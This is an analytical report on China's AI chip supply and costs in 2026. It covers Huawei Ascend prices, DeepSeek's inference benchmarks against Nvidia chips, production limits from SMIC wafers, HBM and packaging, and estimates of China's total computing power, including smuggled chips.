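Real prices give a similar result for Huawei's newest chip. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT card, two people told Reuters, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The same Reuters report put the Ascend 950PR above 80,000 yuan and the older 910C above 110,000, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*.

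Power draw is less certain. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports a measurement of 203 watts on an idle 950PR, so a busy card must draw much more. The table uses an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per card, including its share of servers and cooling, and also tests a higher value for the 950DT. The table excludes software.

| Card | Price (yuan) | Assumed draw | Yearly share of price | Yearly electricity at 0.5 yuan | Saving from half-price electricity |
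|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative chip | 200,000 | 1 kW | 50,000 | 4,380 | 4.0% |
| Ascend 950DT | 250,000 | 1.5 kW | 62,500 | 6,570 | 4.8% |
| Ascend 950DT | 250,000 | 2.5 kW | 62,500 | 10,950 | 7.5% |
| Ascend 910C | 110,000 | 1.5 kW | 27,500 | 6,570 | 9.6% |
| Ascend 950PR | 80,000 | 1.5 kW | 20,000 | 6,570 | 12.4% |

The electricity discount matters more for cheap cards and less where electricity is already cheap, as in Inner Mongolia. It matters most for cards that are already paid for, because electricity is then much of the remaining cost. The subsidy may therefore do more to keep old Huawei chips in use than to increase sales of new ones.

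Changes in the chip's price can easily outweigh the electricity discount. Huawei's September quote for the 950DT was 20% to 50% higher than two months earlier, mainly because high-bandwidth memory had become more expensive. Spread over four years, that increase adds roughly 10,000 to 21,000 yuan a year to the cost of a card, while half-price electricity saves about 3,300 yuan a year.

### What DeepSeek measured

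The formula's denominator used to be mostly guesswork for Chinese chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 hardware, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The release included a table comparing the 950DT with an unnamed rival. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reproduces the main figures.

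| | Ascend 950DT | Rival | Ascend compared with rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input read, tokens per second per card | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Output written, tokens per second per card | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

The rival is probably Nvidia's B200, or the GB200, which combines B200s with an Nvidia processor. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers this from the hardware that DeepSeek's code requires. In November DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Huawei was about two years behind Nvidia. For individual cards, the table suggests a longer lag, since the 950DT does little more than a third of the work of the B200, which belongs to a generation Nvidia introduced in 2024.

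The revenue figures depend heavily on repeated input. DeepSeek's customers often resend the same long documents and conversations, and DeepSeek stores the results of its earlier reading instead of repeating the work. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) puts the share of input that could be reused this way at 97.2%. DeepSeek charges 0.02 yuan per million tokens for repeated text and 1 yuan for new text. By the arithmetic in 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026), a fully loaded Ascend card would bring in 93.7 yuan an hour from input if all of it were new, and 158.8 yuan if 97% were repeated. A company whose customers rarely resend text would earn less from the same card. The ratio between the two cards probably applies to other companies better than the amounts in yuan do.

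The Ascend figures are also limited to two hours on one afternoon, one model and one type of machine, and the revenue line assumes that the cards run at 80% of capacity. The rival's figures come from public benchmarks, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), so they may not reflect a live service. DeepSeek is Huawei's partner and has an interest in a good result, but it published the code, so anyone with a similar Huawei machine can check the Ascend column.

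### Peak speed and real speed

The 950DT compares much worse with the B200 on peak speed than it does in DeepSeek's table. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* gives the Ascend card's peak speed with 8-bit numbers as 804 trillion operations per second, against 4,500 trillion for the B200. That is 18% of the B200's speed, yet the Ascend card earns 37% as much. Under the formula, both figures can be true if the Ascend achieves a larger share of its peak speed than the B200 does. If the B200 achieved 20% of its peak in this work, the Ascend would have to achieve about 42% of its own.

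The Ascend can use a larger share of its peak arithmetic speed than the B200 because it has less arithmetic capacity relative to its memory speed. Its memory is half as fast as the B200's, while its arithmetic is less than a fifth as fast. When a chip is generating an answer, memory speed is usually the bottleneck, so much of the B200's extra arithmetic capacity goes unused. When processing input, the B200 could in principle use all of that capacity, but operators use less to keep waiting times short and limit traffic between cards.

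The gap also changes with the number of users. The 钛媒体 article takes the following speeds for writing answers from DeepSeek's own charts, so they are approximate:

| Users served at once per card | Ascend, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

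With eight users, neither chip has enough work, and the Ascend nearly matches the other chip. But running the Ascend that way costs almost as much as running it with 64 users and produces less than a third of the output. A large service has to keep its cards busy, and according to 钛媒体, the speed at which DeepSeek's users receive answers suggests about 64 users per card. The 93% figure therefore matters mainly to companies that will pay extra for very fast answers.

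Better software probably cannot close the rest of the gap. 赵 reports that in late November, DeepSeek's routine for attention, a demanding step, was already using 98.5% of the Ascend's available arithmetic speed when reading and 86.1% when writing. The hardware therefore limits this step, though other parts of the service may have more room for improvement.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

DeepSeek's results also took a lot of specialised work. A model runs on a chip through kernels, small programs that each handle one kind of calculation. To leave Nvidia's CUDA software, engineers must rewrite the kernels and the code that moves data between cards, then check that the model still gives the right answers. One engineer told 凤凰网科技 that adapting models to different chips greatly increased the workload. DeepSeek did much of this work with Huawei. The two released tools for programming Ascend chips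 in September, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). The December code combined the pieces into a working service.

The cost of this work hardly depends on how many chips a company owns. Suppose a full port costs 100 million yuan, a made-up figure, and stays useful for four years. *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (电脑商情在线, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. Spread over that many cards, the port would cost about 160 yuan per card per year. A start-up with 500 cards would pay 50,000 yuan per card per year, nearly as much as the yearly share of the card's price.

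A small firm is also likely to get less out of each chip. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in 26 days as engineers tuned the software for a new DeepSeek model. A gain that large mostly reflects how poor the initial performance was, but a company without such engineers may be stuck near that level. Even a large firm has to pay for porting again when a new model design or chip generation requires changes.

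Free code lowers this barrier considerably for companies that run someone else's model. vLLM is a widely used free inference program, and its guide *DeepSeek V4 Flash* explains how to run that model on a single Huawei server. DeepSeek says its public code is at most 5% slower than the version it uses itself. Its tools also let programmers write for Nvidia and Ascend chips through the same Python interface, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). A start-up with an unusual model gets less help, because it still has to write and tune any kernels it needs that DeepSeek did not.

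Shan and Patel found that Huawei's 950 chips come in many variants, with different numbers of working cores and different amounts of memory, because only some of the parts Huawei receives meet the full specification. Settings that suit DeepSeek's cards may therefore need adjusting for another buyer's cards.

### What parity with Nvidia would take

An Ascend card earns 37.1% as much as a B200, so, as 虎嗅网 points out, it is better value only if it costs less than that share of the B200's cost to own and run. The B200 is a useful benchmark because Chinese firms could rent it abroad without a volume limit until November 2026. Its cost depends heavily on who is paying.

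SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that the total cost of owning a B200 is $1.73 an hour for a large US cloud company. The market rent is much higher, and reached a record $6.11 an hour on 30 May 2026 before falling back, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). In China, a machine with B200s rents for 335,000 yuan a month and one with 950DTs for 90,000, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026). These Chinese rents are the least reliable figures here, because that short article wrongly gives DeepSeek's revenue as its costs. The table assumes eight cards in each machine and 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

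| Price of the B200 | B200, yuan per hour | Ascend cost that would match it | Actual Ascend cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by a large US cloud company | 11.6 | 4.3 | 7.9, owned |
| Rented at the May 2026 record | 41.0 | 15.2 | 15.4, rented |
| Rented in China | 57.4 | 21.3 | 15.4, rented |

The Ascend costs about 69,000 yuan a year and would have to cost less than 38,000 to match the US owner's cost. Half-price electricity lowers the cost to about 66,000 yuan, and free electricity would lower it only to 62,500. To close the gap that remains after the half-price discount, the state would have to pay about 28,000 yuan per card per year. Over four years, that comes to 112,000 yuan per card, or 45% of the purchase price. For DeepSeek's 160,000 cards, the four-year total would be about 18 billion yuan, compared with about 2 billion for the electricity discount. The true gap is probably wider,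 because the Ascend figure leaves out servers, networking and buildings, which a full ownership cost includes.

At Chinese rental prices, the Ascend is already about 28% cheaper than the B200 for the same work, so it needs no further subsidy. It is cheaper because US controls have made Nvidia's chips scarce in China, not because Huawei's chips are cheap to make.

The same pattern holds for the H200, which Washington has licensed but Beijing mostly keeps out. At the unofficial mainland price of more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, each H200 costs at least 187,500 yuan a year before electricity. An Ascend 950DT would match the H200's value for money if it delivered a little over a third of the performance. On paper it has about 41% of the H200's 8-bit arithmetic speed and 83% of its memory speed, so it probably at least matches it on value. If Chinese companies could own H200s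 at the $1.22 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates for large US firms, the Ascend would cost roughly 1.2 to 2.4 times as much for the same work. Beijing's border controls therefore improve Huawei's competitiveness more than cheap electricity does, but they do so by making the H200 more expensive, which leaves AI developers no better off.

Parity may matter less to buyers than these comparisons suggest. With revenue of 117.9 yuan an hour, a 950DT would cover its purchase price in about three months. This ignores staff costs, model training and periods of low demand, but the margin is large enough that a company with plenty of customers would want the card with or without a discount. It would want a B200 even more, since each one brings in nearly three times as much. Its main constraint is delivery, and Huawei may need more than a year to supply the 160,000 cards that DeepSeek wants.

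## How many AI chips China can make

DeepSeek's long wait for its Huawei cards comes from the factories. A finished AI chip usually needs working processor dies, HBM stacks to feed them, and a place on the packaging line that joins the two. The scarcest of these sets the number of chips, just as a workshop with 1,000 bicycle frames and 600 wheels can build only 300 bicycles. As a formula:

finished chips = the smallest of (wafers × working dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

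### A worked example with the Ascend 950DT

Huawei's 950DT has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each. The 96-gigabyte version uses four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

Tom's Hardware relays a 2025 forecast by the analysts at SemiAnalysis that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 of them would be enough for several million Ascend chips a year. A standard wafer has room for about 143 dies of the 950DT's size, but many will have defects. The share that works falls exponentially with the area of the die:

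yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The same calculation gives 35% for 400-square-millimetre dies, or about 50 working dies per wafer, enough for 25 two-die chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce 2 million stacks in 2026. There is no reliable published figure for packaging capacity, but Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, so its packagers can evidently finish more than a million a year.

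| Link | Calculation | 950DTs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 20,000 wafers × 12 months × 50 working dies ÷ 2 | 6 million |
| HBM made in China | 2 million stacks ÷ 4 | 500,000 |
| Packaging | Huawei's recent shipments | More than 1 million |

HBM limits production, so a thousand extra wafers would add no 950DTs. The yield in this example is assumed, but the result does not depend on it. Even if only 12% of the dies worked, the wafers would be enough for about 2 million chips.

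The real number is lower than 500,000 because Huawei does not get all of CXMT's HBM and some chips fail in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the HBM and that 80% of packages work, which lowers the total to 300,000. This is fairly close to Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips from Chinese-made HBM in 2026.

### SMIC's wafers

SMIC has to make these dies without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography machines print circuit patterns with light, and EUV light has a wavelength short enough to print the finest patterns in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes more machine time, costs more and creates more chances for error.

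Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030, which would keep SMIC from going beyond a 5-nanometre-class process this decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. The lack of EUV limits how good each Chinese chip can be, as well as how many SMIC can make.

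Huawei seems to have adapted its design to SMIC's yield. Its 2025 chip, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. At the defect rate in the example above, SMIC would get only about seven 910Cs from a wafer, compared with 25 chips of the 950 series. CFR, a US think tank, noted that the 2026 chip on Huawei's roadmap was weaker than its predecessor and suggested that SMIC's limits could be the reason. The 950 series' smaller dies support this explanation.

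SMIC may not be limiting the total number of Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026. At the assumed defect rate and packaging yield, even making all their dies at SMIC would take about 11,000 wafers a month, less than a fifth of the forecast capacity. Using yields it described as conservative, SemiAnalysis also concluded that SMIC could meet a large domestic demand for processor dies.

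SMIC's factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to 中财网. That figure covers all of SMIC's production, including older processes for simpler chips, so it is a poor measure of how many advanced wafers are available for AI. Huawei's AI chips share the advanced lines with its phone processors and with the AI chips of its rival Cambricon. Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC would have to take wafers from other important customers to give Cambricon more. Wafer supply may therefore be the main limit for a smaller designer, even though memory is the main limit for Huawei.

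### Memory from stockpiles, smugglers and CXMT

Huawei could make far more AI chips in 2025 than Chinese HBM production alone would have allowed, because it had a stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restrictions of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for only 280,000 more of Huawei's 910C chips, because each needs eight stacks and a fifth of the packages fail. Epoch expects this stock to run out in 2026.

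Its estimate for the year adds up the chips that each source of memory can support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

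Only 16% of these chips use Chinese-made HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI derives them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, assuming the memory sold for $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

The HBM limit does not apply to half of the total. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper memory found in phones, and moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed it for reading a user's input, a stage of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed. Using ordinary memory in the 950PR lets Huawei save its HBM for the 950DT. But the slower memory makes the 950PR a poor substitute for the 950DT when writing answers.

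From 2027, Huawei's output of HBM chips will depend mainly on CXMT. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip, so a memory line that begins running in July 2027 would add no AI chips until about December.

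This rapid growth starts from a very small base. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its 2028 output would have the computing power of just under 1 million Nvidia H100s, about 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship that year. If it also got ten times as much HBM through smuggling, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's, but the smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion in 2028.

### Packaging and equipment

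The packager mounts the processor dies and the HBM on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. A failed package can waste all the parts inside it, so better packaging yield saves memory as well as processor dies. If the share of good packages rose from 80% to 90%, Huawei would get 12.5% more chips from the same number of HBM stacks.

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience packaging chips for foreign firms. Yicheng Technology (奕成科技) has raised several billion yuan for advanced packaging and plans to begin volume production in 2027, according to Sina Finance. Packaging will get harder, though, because Huawei wants each of its next two chip generations to double performance. Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, because SMIC's next process would add only about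 20% to transistor density.

The US controls on equipment affect these links unevenly. HBM makers etch tiny vertical channels through each memory die and fill them with copper to connect the layers of a stack. According to Epoch AI's list of chip-stacking tools, export controls cover the machines that fill the channels. They only partly cover the machines that etch them, because they apply to the American supplier but not to Tokyo Electron of Japan. Machines that cut, align and bond dies are mostly uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year.

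Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace the foreign machines. One of them, Naura, presented a machine for bonding dies in March 2026, but that is still far from running it daily in a factory at high yield. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years* reports that Chinese executives at an industry forum in Shanghai the same month spoke of bottlenecks in equipment, small electronic components and skilled staff.

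Money can therefore widen some links much sooner than others:

| Link | What money can buy | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | New lines with mostly uncontrolled tools | About a year for a plant already under way |
| SMIC's advanced wafers | Buildings and older lithography machines, as far as suppliers may sell them | A forecast rise from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month between 2026 and 2027 |
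| Yield | Engineers and trial production | Gradual improvement over years |
| HBM | New lines at CXMT and XMC | About two years to triple wafer starts, then five months to finished chips |
| EUV lithography | Research | After 2030, on Epoch AI's forecast |

These times come from forecasts and company plans, which may slip. They also assume that Washington does not restrict more tools.

### The chips that foreign foundries make

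SMIC does not make every domestic AI chip. Huawei is on the Entity List and cannot openly use TSMC, but some other Chinese designers could use it under conditions that the US rule of November 2026 has tightened.

TSMC reacted within days. It would halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most Chinese AI chip designers would have to use 28- or 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. The resulting chips might be adequate for a camera or a small inference job, but they could not replace a data-centre processor.

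A foundry also can no longer rely on the performance figures its customer provides, as *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) explains. This affects designers of phone, television and car chips too, because they use some of the same processes. Samsung has also paused some deliveries while customers apply for licences, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). It is too early to tell how many AI chips China will lose, because the foundries paused only some orders and Washington may grant some of the licences.

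According to an estimate in China Money Network, foreign foundries will make about a million of China's domestic AI chips in 2026. If those chips were all the size of Huawei's Ascend 950, SMIC could replace them with about 40,000 wafers a year, or 3,300 a month, which is about 5% of its forecast advanced capacity. But the designers would have to redesign each chip for SMIC's process and test it again, which can easily take a year. They would then have to compete with Huawei for wafers and memory.

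### Where the 3.5 million figure comes from

China Money Network puts China's supply of AI chips in 2026 at 3.5 million, including the million from abroad, and demand at more than 5 million. It summarises an article from the Indian news site Moneycontrol, and the original source is probably a Financial Times report of 13 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* covers that report on the same day. Citing industry insiders, it likewise reports that Chinese production is doubling but cannot keep up with demand from the biggest technology companies.

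IDC's shipment counts suggest that 3.5 million cards from Chinese designers in 2026 is closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle. In 2025 Chinese designers had 41% of about 4 million accelerator cards, or roughly 1.6 million, so doubling their shipments would bring them to about 3.3 million. For the first half of 2026, IDC's figures imply a total market of about 2 million cards. Chinese designers had 64% of it, according to 中财网's *AI芯片国产化率升至64% 鸿蒙终端破9500万* (2026), or about 1.3 million. To reach 3.5 million, they would have to ship 2.2 million in the second half, about 70% more than in the first. This is possible, since Huawei planned to start mass production of the 950DT in those months.

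| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Cards from all Chinese designers | About 1.6 million | About 1.3 million in the first half | Shipments in China |
| China Money Network | Domestic AI chips, including those made abroad | Less than half the 2026 figure | 3.5 million | Probably industry insiders |
| Expert hosted by Deutsche Bank | "Domestic chips" | About 4 million | 5 million | Not published |
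| Epoch AI | Huawei's Ascends | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Supply of each type of memory |
| Cambricon's plan | Cambricon's AI chips | 142,000 | 500,000 | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |

The highest estimate, that domestic chip shipments could reach 5 million in 2026, is the hardest to believe. ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* attributes it to an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank. Digital Citizen's *China’s Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* adds that domestic shipments were about 4 million in 2025 and could grow by about 30% a year. But 4 million is IDC's figure for the whole Chinese market in 2025, and Nvidia had more than half of that market. The expert may have meant the whole market or included small chips that other analysts leave out.

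Estimates for Huawei alone agree more closely. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei accelerators in 2025, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on memory chips rather than shipments. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 also matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year, after 572,000 in the first.

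Huawei's revenue forecast gives some reason to doubt the forecast of 1.5 million chips. Earlier in 2026, the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors that year, based on orders it had received, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That works out to $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, but the cheapest 950 card cost about $12,000 in September. Both forecasts could still be right, because prices rose during the year and Huawei may not count the chips it keeps for its own cloud business as sales. If those factors don't explain the gap, Huawei was expecting to sell fewer than 1.5 million chips.

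Cambricon's plan for 500,000 chips in 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware citing Bloomberg, no longer looks achievable. IDC's market-share figures imply that Cambricon shipped about 100,000 in the first half of the year, so it would have to ship about 400,000 in the second.

### Plans for 2027

A fund manager quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) said the market expects Huawei's monthly capacity for the Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960, to rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000, and perhaps to several times that number. This expectation was reported during a rally in chip shares, and Huawei has published no such plan.

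On the wafer forecasts above, CXMT's average HBM capacity in 2027 should be about 2.4 times its 2026 average. If its output of stacks grows in proportion, it will make nearly 5 million that year. If Huawei gets 70% of them, uses four per chip and has the same packaging losses, then by the production formula it could make roughly 700,000 950DTs, or just under 60,000 a month. Better memory yields would raise that number, and the five-month delay would lower it. A total of 100,000 chips a month is therefore plausible if many are 950PRs, which need no HBM. Making 300,000 a month would take about 18 million stacks a year if every chip used HBM, far more than CXMT could supply.

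In October, a Chinese brokerage cited by 中财网 forecast that new domestic capacity would ease the shortage in 2027. It made that forecast before the new US rule threatened supplies of chips from TSMC and Samsung and sent more buyers to domestic suppliers. But people who spoke to Reuters about the new budgets of Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance said that domestic production could not keep pace with demand, AsiaOne reports.

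Huawei can also raise its output and still fall further behind Nvidia. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity would drop from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, because Nvidia is expanding faster.

### Who gets the chips when there are too few

These production figures help explain the long waits. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 950DTs, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst who described waits of over a year, told Kok and colleagues that he expected fierce competition for domestic computing. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are in the best position because they invested early in data centres and hardware, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax will have to rent from their rivals.

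The estimated demand for more than 5 million chips is weaker evidence of a shortage, because demand depends on price and buyers order more than they need when chips are scarce. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards, which would fill about two thirds of the gap between 3.5 million and 5 million. A lack of chips may also be one reason three of the sources in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne expect Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow, even though the companies want more computing.

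When manufacturing capacity limits supply, state subsidies for purchases cannot increase the number of chips available that year. Suppose Huawei can deliver 100,000 cards. Internet companies would buy all of them at up to 250,000 yuan each, and state computing centres would buy 40,000 at up to 230,000 yuan each. Without a subsidy, the internet companies outbid the centres and get every card.

If the government then gives the centres 30,000 yuan per card, they can offer up to 260,000 yuan. The price settles at 250,000 yuan, the centres get 40,000 cards, and the internet companies get the remaining 60,000. The subsidy costs the government 1.2 billion yuan, and Huawei still makes 100,000 cards. It shifts computing power from companies that train and serve AI models to centres that may have fewer users. A subsidy for start-ups could put the chips to better use, but it would also take them from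 other buyers.

Huawei sets the price of its cards rather than auctioning them, and it may keep that price below what buyers would pay to please large customers or the government. In that case, a subsidy makes the waiting list longer, and Huawei decides whom to supply first, perhaps with advice from officials. A buyer with a close relationship to Huawei, such as DeepSeek, may then get cards sooner than one with more money.

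In 2025 Chinese companies were reluctant to buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D because they thought it too expensive for its performance. After Nvidia discontinued the card, its price in China reportedly doubled, according to 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. Huawei's prices have risen too. In September it quoted a price for the 950DT that was nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed.

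Higher prices can increase output later by giving SMIC a reason to move wafers from phone processors to AI chips and CXMT a reason to make more HBM instead of ordinary memory. A subsidy for buyers can therefore help pay for new production indirectly, but the new memory lines would take just as long to build, and in the meantime much of the money would go to companies that already have chips to sell. Higher prices also make smuggling more profitable.

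## How much computing power Chinese firms have

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese AI companies have Nvidia chips that they bought legally before each new US rule, chips smuggled into China, and chips they rent abroad. The compute gap is the AI computing power available to US firms divided by the total available to Chinese firms from all these sources. A gap of 6x means that US firms have six times as much.

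Analysts usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about 41% of the H100's speed, so 1,000 of them count as about 410 H100s. By January 2026 the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

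### Four sources of computing power

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter's analyst Aqib Zakaria published in April 2026. Zakaria is 90% confident that the true figure lies within each range given.

| Source | Best estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legally imported chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
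| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Overseas rental | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose accounts show roughly what they sold to China. Nearly half of the total comes from 1.5 million H20s. The figure predates the H200 deliveries of August 2026 and excludes gaming and workstation cards, of which Chinese companies have bought more than a million, so it probably understates the computing power they can use for inference.

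Chips designed by Huawei, including those TSMC made for it, provide 78% of the domestic computing power. Alibaba's T-Head sold 470,000 chips, but together they have only as much computing power as 70,500 H100s.

A day later, Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk published another estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the second method involves even more guesswork, and ChinaTalk claims only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

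Chinese official figures are lower. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), China had 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers, and the research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of that year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, 1,037 exaflops equal about 1.05 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. The official count probably leaves out smuggled chips, which would explain all but about 300,000 of the difference.

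The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated a higher total, 4.6 million, in the autumn of 2026, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Like ChinaTalk, IFP counted domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Some of the difference must be growth, since the estimates are about half a year apart and Chinese designers were shipping more than 200,000 cards a month. But 4.6 million is also within ChinaTalk's range, so the estimates could differ this much even without growth.

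### What the unit leaves out

H100 equivalents don't account for memory. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, though ChinaTalk considers it arguably better for inference. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. That higher total would be a fair measure of capacity for answering chatbot questions, but it would be misleading for a company that wants to train a new model.

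Counting in H100 equivalents can also overstate a chip's performance. By its specifications, Huawei's 910C equals 0.77 of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well, according to CFR. At that rate, the 650,000 units in ChinaTalk's count equal 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000. The measure seems to understate the newer 950DT, at least in inference, because in DeepSeek's tests it performed twice as well relative to Nvidia's B200 as its peak speed would predict.

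Chips add to a firm's computing power only when they are running. The 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong would count as 600,000 H100s, or 13% of IFP's total, but they can't be used until they have electricity and permission to cross the border. It is also uncertain how many smuggled chips are running, because Nvidia will not service them. A company can replace a faulty card in a small server fairly easily, but a large training run may stop whenever one of its thousands of chips fails.

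### The estimates of smuggling

All estimates of smuggling depend heavily on guesses about undetected shipments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the quantity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Epoch gets an estimate of about 530,000 by assuming that these cover about a quarter of the real quantity and making deductions for false allegations and chips that never arrived. A separate estimate, based on the size of the resale market in China, is about 700,000.

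The two methods roughly agree, which is some evidence for the result, but both give very wide ranges. Investigators could plausibly be detecting 10% of smuggling or 80%, and Epoch finds too little evidence to choose between those figures.

Epoch's estimate is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100 equivalents but only 23% higher in number of chips (466,000 against 378,000). Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast as the H100.

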